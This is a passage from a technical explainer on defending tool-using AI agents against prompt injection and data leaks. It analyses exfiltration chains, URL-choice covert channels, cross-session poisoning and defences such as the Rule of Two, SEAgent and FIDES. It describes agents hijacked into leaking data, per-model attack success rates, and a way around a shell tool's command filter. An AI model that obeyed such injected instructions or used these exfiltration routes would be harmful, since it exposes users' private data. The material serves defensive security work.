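The reasoning is that if an address was public independently of the conversation, nobody can have built it from the user's data. An address with Maria Lind's name just added to it would almost certainly not match any public address. This test is much better than allowing only GET requests, because it checks the address itself, which carried the data in ShadowLeak.

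The assistant would also have to ask someone before opening some addresses that are private for good reason. For example, a parcel's tracking page often has the tracking number in its address, so it probably isn't in any public index. The courier is entitled to the number because it issued it, but the index doesn't record who may know what.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it aims to detect when information from the conversation would be sent to a third party. The software then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. It also covers searches in Deep Research, which matters because a search query can leak a private fact even when the search engine's address is well known. For the query about the insulin pump, a useful warning would show the customer's name, so the user could remove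 it and still get an answer about courier delays.

OpenAI's guarantee covers only quiet leaks through the address itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false statements or injected instructions, so an external read can bring in untrusted content even where leaking data through it is much harder. The protection also has to cover every place where an application makes requests. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, was once missing from the macOS and iOS apps.

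### When the choice of address is the message

Even if every address is public and contains nothing private, which one the agent opens can reveal private information. Suppose the assistant opens a debt-advice site only when a customer's account is overdue. A visit just after a particular customer writes in would suggest to the site's operator that this customer owes money, and no visit would suggest the opposite.

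Denning called this an implicit flow. In her example, a program sets a variable $b$ to 0 only if a secret value $a$ is 0. If $b$ started as something else, anyone who inspects it afterwards learns whether $a$ was 0, even when the program never changed $b$. Her model therefore requires that the secret's class be allowed to flow to every place whose contents depend on the secret. For an agent, this means checking both the text of an address and what influenced the choice of that address.

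The amount that a choice can carry has a simple upper limit. If an observer can distinguish visits to $n$ addresses, one visit picks out one of $n$ possibilities and conveys at most $\log_2 n$ bits. A series of $k$ visits has $n^k$ possible orders, so it conveys at most

$$\log_2(n^k) = k \log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

A ten-digit telephone number needs about 33.2 bits, since there are $10^{10}$ of them. The minimum number of visits falls quickly as the list of addresses grows:

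| Addresses the observer can monitor | Most bits per visit | Fewest visits for a ten-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 34 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 3 |

*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes ZombieAgent, an attack that used this channel against ChatGPT. Radware developed it after OpenAI had fixed an earlier attack, ShadowLeak. The fix stopped the agent from adding private data to a URL, but the agent could still send the data out one character at a time by choosing from a prepared set of URLs that differed by one character. OpenAI then restricted which links from emails ChatGPT may open. A link can qualify by appearing in a well-known public index, among other conditions.

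The index makes the attack harder because an attacker needs addresses that the crawler has already recorded. That isn't much of an obstacle for someone with a large website. Embrace The Red notes that a larger site or blog probably has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, and that an attacker could use thousands. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its technical paper on the design.

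Embrace The Red suggests caching each response for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Both would make it harder to send repeated characters. But with 36 addresses and no repeats, an observer who can see the order of the visits can still receive up to about 140 bits in a session. If the requests arrive in no reliable order, the observer learns only which addresses were visited, which leaves 36 bits. Either amount is enough for the telephone number but not for a document of any length.

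Limiting the number of external requests further reduces how much data can leak. Five visits, each to one of 36 addresses, can still encode about 60 million different messages ($36^5$), enough to reveal a six-digit login code or a yes-or-no medical result. Such a limit suits the support assistant, which may need only one tracking page per ticket, much better than a research agent that opens hundreds of pages. The timing of requests can also carry information, and Denning's model does not cover such covert channels. To prevent the choice of addresses from leaking any private data, the software would have to decide which pages to visit before the agent read anything private.

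## What changes when several tools are available in one session

A call to fetch_page can leak only what is already in the agent's context. If the support assistant has opened nothing private, the address it requests can't reveal anything about a customer, but after it has opened Maria Lind's message, the address can reveal that she needs an insulin pump. The tool's label and the rule for its category are the same in both cases.

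When several tools are available in one session, the model writes each new request from the whole context, so data from any source can reach any sink that the agent uses later. A session of 40 calls has 780 pairs of an earlier and a later call (40 × 39 ÷ 2), and data could pass between the calls in each pair. A client that judges each call separately makes 40 decisions and checks none of the pairs. Model Context Protocol points out that users also routinely combine tools from several servers in one session.

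### Counting the support assistant's chains

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an entry that brings the injected text into the context, a private source that supplies something worth stealing, and an exit that carries it out. The support assistant's tools fill these roles as follows:

- Entries: read_inbox and fetch_page, because strangers write emails and web pages.
- Private sources: read_inbox and search_files.
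- Exits: fetch_page and send_email.

A chain takes one tool from each list, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 chains. A tool can appear in a chain twice. For example, an injected email could make the assistant open another customer's email with read_inbox and put that email's contents in a URL that it requests with fetch_page.

The update_ticket tool is on none of the lists as long as only staff can read tickets. If customers can read them too, it becomes another exit, and the number of chains rises to 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. The table shows how many chains remain when an administrator removes some tools.

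| Tools available | Only staff read tickets | Customers read tickets |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8 | 12 |
| All except send_email | 4 | 8 |
| No write tools | 4 | 4 |
| No external tools | 0 | 2 |

The second row also applies when an administrator lets everything run except external writes, which a person must approve. Even if the reviewer catches every bad email, at least half of the chains remain. Making the assistant read-only leaves four chains, because fetch_page can still send data out. Removing both external tools works better against theft, but the assistant then can't answer customers.

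These counts exclude leaks through the displayed reply, as in EchoLeak, because those need no exit tool. The counts also don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. But they can grow quickly as tools are added. A shell with network access can act as an entry, a private source and an exit, so adding one to the original five tools would raise the count from 8 to 27 (3 × 3 × 3).

### The lethal trifecta

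Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, and warns against giving one agent all three. An attacker can easily trick such an agent into handing over the data.

The warning applies mainly to people who assemble their own set of tools. When researchers found leaks of this kind in commercial products, the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data left the system. No vendor can do that for a user who connects one developer's mail server to another developer's browser tool, because neither developer controls the combination.

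Willison distrusts products that promise to detect injected instructions, and argues that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) later described strong evidence for this view. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. People in an online competition defeated all of them.

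### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. It gives a letter to each of three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session. If a task requires all three and the agent can't start a new context, it must be supervised by a person or through some other reliable check.

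Meta's rule covers more than the trifecta does. The trifecta is about data theft, so it includes only writes that can send data to an outsider. Property C of Meta's rule includes any change of state, such as deleting a table, and property B includes systems that are sensitive for reasons other than secrecy.

The three properties don't line up with the four permission categories:

| Category | A: untrusted input | B: private data or sensitive systems | C: change or communication |
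|---|---|---|---|
| Internal read | If outsiders can write what the tool reads | Usually | No, if the read has no side effects |
| External read | Yes | If the user is logged in to a private account | Yes, through the address |
| Internal write | Rarely | If misuse of the system would do harm | Yes |
| External write | Rarely | If the tool controls something valuable, such as a bank account | Yes |

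An agent with only read_inbox and fetch_page has all three Rule of Two properties, although both tools are read-only. An administrator therefore can't check an agent against the rule by looking at which categories are switched on. For each tool, the administrator also has to know who can write the text it returns, how sensitive its data is and who can see what it sends.

### Email-Bot and the one-way switch

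Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email instructs it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta describes three ways to prevent this:

- Without A, Email-Bot processes only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends.
- Without B, it has no access to sensitive data or systems, perhaps because it runs in a test environment.
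- Without C, it can send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Only the restriction on sending would suit the support assistant, which has to read mail from strangers and would be of little use without access to real mail. Even for a private user, a list of trusted senders is imperfect, since a friend may forward a stranger's text.

Approval for send_email wouldn't be enough, however, because fetch_page can also communicate externally. Meta's example travel assistant therefore allows only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed. It also asks a person to confirm any action, such as a booking. For the support assistant, a person would have to approve ticket updates as well as emails, which would mean the 400 decisions a day calculated earlier.

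Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. Its example is an agent that starts with A and C on the open web and then gains B once communication is off. The support assistant could do this as follows:

1. The assistant starts with only fetch_page and reads couriers' public notices about delays. A page may contain injected instructions, but the context holds no private data to steal.
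2. The client disables fetch_page and send_email.
3. The client enables read_inbox and search_files. The assistant may still obey an instruction from a page it read in step 1, but it has no tool that can send the data out.

The switch has to be one-way, because if the client turned fetch_page back on in the same session, the context would contain both the private data and the instruction to send it. The client also has to disable update_ticket in step 2, even if only staff can read tickets, because an injected instruction could otherwise alter customers' records. Ordinary code, not the model, has to make the switch.

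This arrangement suits tasks that begin with public research. But the support assistant usually has to read private data before it goes to the web, because it learns from the customer's message which courier's page it needs.

### Untrusted input and the power to change things

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covered changes of state, but he soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He added that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

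One of the framework's creators replied that B covers every sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B may freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only ones that aren't sensitive, such as a closed sandbox. Meta also changed the label in the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it makes B much harder to apply, because someone has to decide which systems belong in it. If B includes every system whose misuse would do serious harm, an agent without B can't do serious harm by definition. But a company's public status page contains no secrets, so an administrator who thinks of B as "private data" would leave it out. An injected instruction could then make the agent announce a false outage there.

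Attackers can also do harm through very small changes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a scenario in which a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. An instruction in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. No data leaves the mailbox and the only stored change is to the message's "unread" flag, but the user may miss the deadline.

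Meta says the rule is not sufficient. It doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false statements in a reply. A design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, including background tasks where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

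### How common the parts of a chain are

Zhao and colleagues labelled 12,230 public MCP tools and confirmed that 1,062 (8.7%) can serve as part of a chain. These included 487 entries, 406 private sources and 190 exits.

A reviewer looking for tools that could fill all three roles, and so carry out a whole theft alone, would find only two, one of which runs shell commands. But there are about 37.6 million ways to combine one of the 487 entries with one of the 406 private sources and one of the 190 exits. No user installs all of these tools, and many combinations would make little sense, but three ordinary tools are enough for a theft.

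Reviewing whole servers would help only slightly. Of the 1,360 servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one usable tool, but only two had tools for all three roles. The tools for the missing roles usually come from another server the same user has installed.

Dangerous combinations also occur within a single server. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the code of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Their software reported 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) depended on more than one tool. They tried to reproduce 20 of these multi-tool reports in a sandbox and succeeded with 19. When they ran only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, the harmful effect did not occur in any of them.

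In one example, a server has a tool that writes files and another that runs shell commands. The shell tool refuses dangerous commands, but it checks only the text of the command, not the files it runs. An agent can therefore write a forbidden command to a file with the first tool and run that file with the second. Someone testing the shell tool alone would see it refuse the command and might reasonably conclude that the check worked.

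### How often attacks on a chain succeed

Zhao and colleagues tested whether such chains work in practice by building ten of them from tools on mostly popular servers. Nine chains combined tools from different servers at random, and the tenth used three tools from one mail server. In each trial, a user asked the coding application Cursor to retrieve content, which contained an injected instruction. The researchers then checked whether private data had reached the intended recipient.

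Nine of the ten chains succeeded at least once in ten trials, but this measure counts a chain that worked once the same as one that worked eight times. Across all 100 trials, the attack succeeded 36 times. The chain that never worked combined a web crawler, a tool for reading work plans and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. The researchers concluded that attacks succeed more often when the tools are related, which is a concern for the support assistant because its tools all belong to the same job.

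They then tested one chain, from a web page to a local file to an email, with seven choices of model in up to five clients. They used three versions of the injected instruction and tried each version five times in each client. These are the combined results:

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's automatic choice of model | 9 of 15 | 60% |
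| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |

The model mattered most, but the client also made a difference. GPT-4.1 followed the injected instruction in 9 of 15 trials in Codex but only 3 of 60 across the other four clients. The zeros at the bottom of the table are encouraging, but they apply to only three versions of one attack, and an attacker who saw those fail would try others.

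All the clients ran tool calls automatically, so nobody had a chance to refuse the email. Many users work this way. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approve all calls automatically. In 2026, Willison reported that Claude Code's auto mode had become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a larger test, a competition that also used models from 2025. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

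Participants in the competition could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made some things easier than they would be for attackers in practice. However, most scenarios also required the agent's final reply to hide what had happened, which made success harder. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so even a low success rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would expect one success in 200 attempts.

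According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers held further rounds through August 2026. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier automated methods, which train one language model to attack another, found no successful attack on frontier models, though OpenAI's internal attacker, GPT-Red, reportedly found some. A better model is less likely to run a chain, but all the tools in the chain are still available to it.

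### A support ticket as the exit

Not every theft needs an external tool. Supabase hosts databases for app developers and publishes an MCP server that lets agents work with them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis in which all the data stayed inside one database until the attacker looked at it:

1. An attacker files a support ticket that contains injected instructions.
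2. A developer asks an agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets, which brings the instructions into the context.
3. The agent reads a private table of access tokens from the same database.
4. The agent adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

The agent made only internal reads and one internal write. A rule requiring approval for every external write would not have applied, and an outbound proxy that allowed the connection to the database would have let all the calls through. The internal write let data out because the attacker could read the ticket. The same can happen with the support assistant if customers can read their tickets, which is why two chains remain after an administrator removes both external tools.

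The developer's agent also had far more access than the attacker. Supabase's row-level security can restrict users to their own rows, but the agent connected through a role exempt from those restrictions. Supabase said in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the server in the demonstration had higher privileges. It added that nobody had reported a real leak of a customer's data through MCP.

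A read-only limit would have stopped this theft. Supabase's current read-only mode runs queries as a database user that can't write, and disables the server's other tools for making changes. The agent could still read the tokens, but it couldn't copy them into the ticket. Willison notes that this removes one part of the trifecta. But if the developer also connected a tool like fetch_page, the agent would again have a way to send the tokens out.

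Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, because the agent may reveal private data in other ways. The company found that adding warnings to query results, telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Above all, it recommends never connecting an agent directly to production data. Developers can instead give the agent a test database or anonymised records, so that a successful attack exposes nothing valuable.

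### Chains that continue in a later session

Meta's rule applies within a session and starts over when a new session begins with a fresh context. This works only if nothing from the old session reaches the new one. A commentary that shares the title of Meta's post, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. The term should cover at least any internal state that survives the session.

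Suppose the company keeps a file of tips for its agents. On Monday, an agent that sorts enquiries from a public web form adds a tip. This agent has A and C, because it reads strangers' text and can write to the file. On Tuesday, the support assistant reads only internal files, including the tips, and sends emails. It appears to have only B and C. But if Monday's agent copied an injected instruction into the file, the assistant now has all three properties, and the instruction looks like advice from within the company.

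Neither session breaks the Rule of Two if the administrator counts every internal file as trusted. The attacker doesn't need to be active on Tuesday, and someone investigating the theft might find nothing suspicious in that day's emails or web pages. To prevent this, the client would have to treat the tips file as untrusted once an agent that had read strangers' text wrote to it.

A write can also have a lasting effect without a later agent acting on it. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which an instruction in a chat channel makes an agent change a startup file on the user's computer, so that the attacker's program runs every time the user opens a new terminal. The agent's call is categorized as an ordinary write to a local file, which does not indicate that the effect will outlast the session.

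Tool definitions can change between sessions too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "rug pull", in which a server shows the user a harmless tool description at approval and replaces it later. The new description enters the context with the tool list, so it can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. The paper recommends requiring fresh approval whenever a tool's definition changes.

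### Chains that pass through a more privileged agent

An attacker who can't reach a valuable tool directly may be able to reach something that can use it. A hijacked agent is one example of this confused deputy problem, which can also arise between servers or between agents.

A malicious MCP server can leak data without its own access to files or email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the server's tool descriptions can change how the agent uses a trusted mail server, so the attacker can send data out using the mail server's permissions. The mail server receives a valid request from a client it trusts and can't detect that another server's text prompted it. The paper therefore argues for isolating each capability and data flow as well as each server.

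Dividing the work among several agents doesn't solve the problem if they can send each other requests. Suppose the company splits its support assistant into a triage agent with read_inbox and a refunds agent with search_files and send_email. The triage agent can't send data outside the company, and the refunds agent receives messages only from the triage agent. But if an email with injected instructions makes the triage agent ask for a customer's file to be sent to a new address, the refunds agent may treat this as a normal request.

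The tools form two chains. Both have read_inbox as the entry and send_email as the exit, but the private data comes from the mailbox in one and from the files in the other. Neither agent has all the tools for either chain, so the administrator has to treat the tools of all agents that can exchange messages as one set.

The division can still be useful if the company restricts the messages. The refunds agent could accept only a ticket number, look up that ticket and reply only to the customer who opened it. The triage agent could not then specify another recipient or pass on free-text instructions. The refunds agent should also have access only to that customer's records, because otherwise anyone who writes in could exploit its wider access.

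### Over-sharing without an attacker

A chain of tools can leak data without an injection, because a leak needs only a private source and an exit. The support assistant has 2 × 2 = 4 such pairs, or 6 if customers can read tickets. The Rule of Two permits an agent that processes only trusted inputs to have both access to private data (B) and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C), but that agent can still send out more data than it should.

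Lin and colleagues, whose tests found over-sharing on about a third of the paths from a source to a sink, define it with sets:

$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

$D_{total}$ is everything the source returned, and $D_{trans}$ is the part of it that reached the sink. $D_{int}$ is what the user meant to send, and $D_{nec}$ is anything else the task requires. The rest of $D_{trans}$ is over-shared data, $D_{OE}$. In the auditor example, the user meant to send the payment date, so the card number and security code belong to $D_{OE}$.

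A path counted as over-sharing if any of up to five prompts caused it. Agents over-shared in 26% of individual runs (2,896 of 11,009). About 80% of the data fields sent in those 2,896 runs were neither intended nor necessary, and some contained login secrets or customers' personal details in bulk.

All five agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the same tools, but Claude Code over-shared in 12% of runs and Codex in 34%, with Hermes, OpenClaw and Gemini CLI in between. The software around the model therefore has a large effect on over-sharing, perhaps because it determines how much of a tool's result the agent keeps and passes on. The figures don't show how these products behave with the models their makers normally supply.

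The kind of work mattered even more, with agents over-sharing in 42% of runs that involved social platforms and 5% of those that involved data analysis. An administrator can reduce the risk by giving the agent sources that return less data. If the auditor's assistant had a tool that returned only payment dates, the card number would never enter the context, and no later call could send it.

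## Rules that follow data from one tool to the next

A client can strengthen its categories by recording whether the session has already read something private. The support assistant could then fetch any public page at the start of a session but would lose that ability once it opened Maria Lind's message. Each tool keeps its class, but the rule now covers data moving from one tool to another.

### One mark on the session

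Security engineers call such a record taint, a mark on data or on a whole session showing that private or untrusted content has entered it. The simplest version is one flag, $p$, which starts at 0. After each call to a tool $t$, the client sets

$$p' = p \lor \text{private}(t)$$

where $\text{private}(t)$ is 1 if the tool returns private data and $\lor$ means "or". Once the flag is 1, it stays at 1 until the session ends, and the client refuses every external call. In a session of 40 calls, this single bit covers every pair that starts with a private read, because a read on the second call still counts on the fortieth.

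A client could add a second flag for untrusted content and refuse external calls only when both flags are 1. This would apply Meta's Rule of Two during the session instead of at setup. An assistant that had read only the company's own documents could still send email. But the rule would not prevent over-sharing, because an agent can send an auditor a card number without any attacker's help.

Either version stops the support assistant almost at once. A customer's email is both private and untrusted, so opening it sets both flags, and the client then blocks the assistant's reply to that customer.

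### The Chinese Wall

Rules that depend on past access are much older than AI agents. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash described one, which they called the Chinese Wall, for consultants who advise competing companies. It puts competitors' files in the same conflict-of-interest class. A consultant may start with any company in the class, but after opening its files can't open those of its competitors. Someone who has read Bank A's files can't open Bank B's, but can still open an oil company's.

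The policy also limits writing. According to UT Austin's *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a consultant may write to one company's files only if they can't read unsanitised information about any other company. Without this rule, someone could copy Bank A's plans into the oil company's files, where a colleague who works for Bank B might find them. Sanitised information, which no longer reveals the company it came from, is exempt.

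For an agent, private records and the public web can take the place of the two banks. But the order matters more than it does for a consultant. An agent that reads the web first can then safely open private records, as long as it can no longer send anything out.

The Chinese Wall had the same practical problem as the session flag. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, observed that the original model lets a subject get write access to only one object, and only early on. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, argued that the model was too restrictive for practical systems. Similarly, a support assistant under the session flag can no longer write to customers once it has read their requests.

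### SEAgent's graph of calls

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps a more detailed record than a flag. It builds a graph whose nodes are tool calls, agents, users and databases. An arrow runs from the agent to a tool call when the agent makes the call, and another runs back when the tool returns a result. If the assistant opens an email and then asks to change a ticket, the graph contains the path read_inbox → assistant → update_ticket.

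Following Ji and colleagues' criteria, and the labels they gave to similar tools, an administrator might fill in SEAgent's five labels for the support assistant like this:

| Tool | Object | Action | Sensitivity | Integrity of result | Privacy of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | EXTERNAL | READ | HIGH | UNFILTERED | PERSONAL |
| search_files | LOCAL | READ | HIGH | TRUSTED | PERSONAL |
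| update_ticket | EXTERNAL | WRITE | MODERATE | TRUSTED | GENERAL |
| fetch_page | EXTERNAL | READ | LOW | UNFILTERED | GENERAL |
| send_email | EXTERNAL | EXECUTE | MODERATE | TRUSTED | GENERAL |

The mailbox and ticket system are EXTERNAL here because outside providers host them. Sending an email is EXECUTE because SEAgent uses that label for operations with an observable effect beyond changing stored data.

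A rule has three parts. The goal is to allow, deny or ask. The path is a pattern of nodes, in which an asterisk can stand for any node. The condition tests the labels of the nodes on the path, or compares an argument with a text pattern. Before each call runs, SEAgent decides as follows:

1. It sorts the rules so that the most specific come first, meaning those that name particular nodes and use few wildcards.
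2. It looks for a path in the graph that fits the first rule's pattern.
3. If it finds one, it tests the rule's condition.
4. If the condition holds, that rule's goal is the decision. Otherwise, SEAgent moves on to the next rule.
5. If no rule matches, the call runs.

Because the first match wins, a specific allow rule overrides a general deny rule, whereas Anthropic's kit for building agents checks deny rules first. SEAgent's order makes exceptions easy to write, but also easy to create by accident. When a rule requires the user's approval, the user can choose to always allow the pattern, and SEAgent then adds a specific allow rule that takes priority. A user who does this for a harmless call may also allow a later harmful call that matches the same pattern.

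### The published rules and the support assistant

Ji and colleagues tested four rules, all of which deny the later call:

| Rule | Earlier node | Later tool |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | An EXTERNAL tool with an UNFILTERED result | Any WRITE or EXECUTE tool of MODERATE or HIGH sensitivity |
| Email | A HIGH-sensitivity tool with a PERSONAL result | send_email |
| Database | An UNFILTERED database | Any tool above LOW sensitivity |
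| Agent | An UNFILTERED agent | Any tool above LOW sensitivity |

The first two rules apply to the support assistant. Suppose an email contains an injected instruction to find another customer's file and send it to a stranger. The assistant opens the email with read_inbox, finds the file with search_files and requests send_email. The injection rule matches because the email came from outside, and the email rule matches because both earlier reads returned personal data. SEAgent blocks the call regardless of how the attacker worded the email.

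The same rules also block the assistant's ordinary work. After it reads Maria Lind's question about her parcel, the injection rule denies the ticket update and the reply, and the email rule also denies the reply. The administrator could change the goal from deny to ask, but that would bring back the 400 approvals a day. A specific allow rule for the path from read_inbox to update_ticket would restore ticket updates, but an attacker's email could then trigger them too.

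A better exception would let the assistant reply only to the person who wrote in. SEAgent's published rule language can't express this, because it compares arguments with fixed text and can't compare one call's recipient with the sender in another call's result.

The graph can also link several agents. Ji and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a search agent from an unverified source told a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The agent rule blocked this because the path started at an UNFILTERED agent. But the published matching procedure compares a pattern only with paths of the same length, so an asterisk stands for exactly one node. If an email passed through the company's own triage agent and then its refunds agent, the path would be one node too long for the injection rule to match. An administrator with several agents should test such a path before relying on the rule.

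### A private read followed by an external read

Suppose the assistant opens Maria Lind's message and then puts her name and a mention of her insulin pump into a URL that it requests with fetch_page. The injection rule doesn't match, because it covers only later calls that write or execute, and the table labels fetch_page as READ. The email rule covers only send_email. No other rule applies, so SEAgent allows the request by default.

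Ji and colleagues do not report testing this sequence, so this is a deduction from the published rules. It also depends on how fetch_page is labeled. The human annotators labeled the web-page tool EXECUTE and MODERATE, while the language model labeled it READ and LOW. If fetch_page had the annotators' labels, the injection rule would block it after read_inbox. The rule would also block a second fetch_page after the first, which would make web research impossible. It would still miss a leak from search_files to fetch_page, because search_files is LOCAL.

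If fetch_page is labeled READ, the email rule stops only four of the eight attack chains counted earlier. Those four end in send_email, and the four that end in fetch_page get through. With the annotators' labels, the injection rule stops all eight, because every chain begins with an unfiltered external source.

An administrator can close the gap by adding a rule:

```
Goal ask
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:fetch_page
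Rule A.privacy=="PERSONAL"
```

The rule names fetch_page because a rule for every external read would also cover the hosted mailbox, which is EXTERNAL too. The assistant would then need approval each time it opened a second email. SEAgent has no label that separates the company's account at a provider from the public web.

The narrower rule still interrupts every parcel check that follows a customer's message. A condition on the address could exempt the courier's website, as long as it matches the site's actual host. If it matched the courier's name anywhere in the address, it would also exempt an attacker's site that used the courier's name as a folder name.

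*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a central server that checks each call against rules about the agent's identity, the tool's attributes and arguments, the target address and the session's history. A single rule could therefore apply when an agent has already read private data and then calls a tool with an unfamiliar target address. Connecting an existing agent takes about ten lines of code, and one server can cover many agents. Luo and colleagues report no attack tests, so the evidence so far is about ease of installation.

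### What SEAgent's results measure

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that injects instructions into the data an agent reads during office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Without a defence, 39.14% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 10.42% in the travel tasks to 84.13% in the chat tasks, which used Slack. With SEAgent, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo or on an extended version of a second benchmark, InjecAgent.

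These results are strong evidence that rules about paths work when they cover the way an attacker sends data out, but weaker evidence about attacks that use a way the rules omit. In InjecAgent's data-theft tests, for example, the stolen data always leaves through a tool for sending Gmail messages, which is the kind of tool the email rule names. A version of that benchmark in which data left through a web address would be a much harder test.

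The result also depends on correct labels. When the language model and the human annotators disagreed about an InjecAgent tool, Ji and colleagues used the human label. A company that accepted the model's labels without checking them could have a weaker defence, as the disagreement over web pages shows.

Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how SEAgent affects ordinary work. It raised no false alarms on tasks that used one or two tools, and its false-positive rate was 5.13% on tasks with three or more. SEAgent wrongly flagged only two of these longer tasks, which implies a sample of about 39. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as TRUSTED in a real deployment. This would prevent the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would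 also make SEAgent trust text that an attacker could have written.

The injection rule would probably disrupt a support team's work more than the API-Bank results suggest. The support assistant reads a stranger's message at the start of nearly every task and needs to write something at the end, and the rule denies that sequence.

SEAgent also limits how far its marks spread. After each round, which covers one user request and the resulting work, it clears the graph and the agent's context. Otherwise, a web search could block a later, unrelated request. If the next request depends on earlier results, a language model picks the relevant entries from a stored history, and SEAgent restores their links to the graph. The model returns only the entries' numbers, so it can't add text of its own.

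However, it can leave out something the agent needs. With this memory component on, SEAgent's tool calls were correct 68.29% of the time on average, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent. Most of the loss came in tasks with two tools, where accuracy fell from 74.39% to 50%. In a separate test with several agents, the rule checks took less than a hundredth of a second on average.

### FIDES: labels on each piece of data

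SEAgent labels a tool once, so a public notice and a medical record from the same mailbox get the same treatment. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, labels the data instead. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each item an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of people who may read it. If a text draws on two items with permitted readers $S_1$ and $S_2$, only the people in both sets may read it:

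$$S = S_1 \cap S_2$$

FIDES then allows a message to be sent to a group of recipients $R$ only if $R \subseteq S$, so every recipient is allowed to read all the data that went into it. This rule uses Denning's lattice, with sets of readers as the security classes.

The rule can allow one reply to a customer and block another, depending on the data in each, which a list of approved recipients couldn't do. Maria Lind and the support staff may read her order, and anyone may read the refund policy, so a reply that draws on both can go to her. If an injected instruction makes the assistant add another customer's order history, only the staff may read the combined text, and FIDES blocks the reply. It would also block the search for "courier delays Leeds insulin pump Maria Lind", because the search company isn't a permitted reader.

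A second policy deals with integrity. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it. But if the model reads a stranger's email, everything it writes afterwards counts as influenced by that email, because nobody can tell which parts of its context it used. FIDES gets around this by hiding the email:

1. A tool returns data that would taint the context.
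2. FIDES stores the data and gives the model only the name of a variable, such as "email 1".
3. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents when the call runs.
4. If someone has to interpret the contents, a separate language model with no tools does so and puts its answer in a new variable.

For example, the main model could ask for a summary of three emails and send it to the user's manager without reading a word of them. An injected instruction might spoil the summary but couldn't change the recipient. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, and with the policies on, no real injection succeeded. (The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers checked these and rejected them.)

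FIDES controls direct flows of data but not implicit ones, so an observer could still learn something from which tools the agent calls, or in what order. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but concluded that it would in effect forbid any publicly visible write after a secret read.

### Agent-Sentry: the origin of each argument

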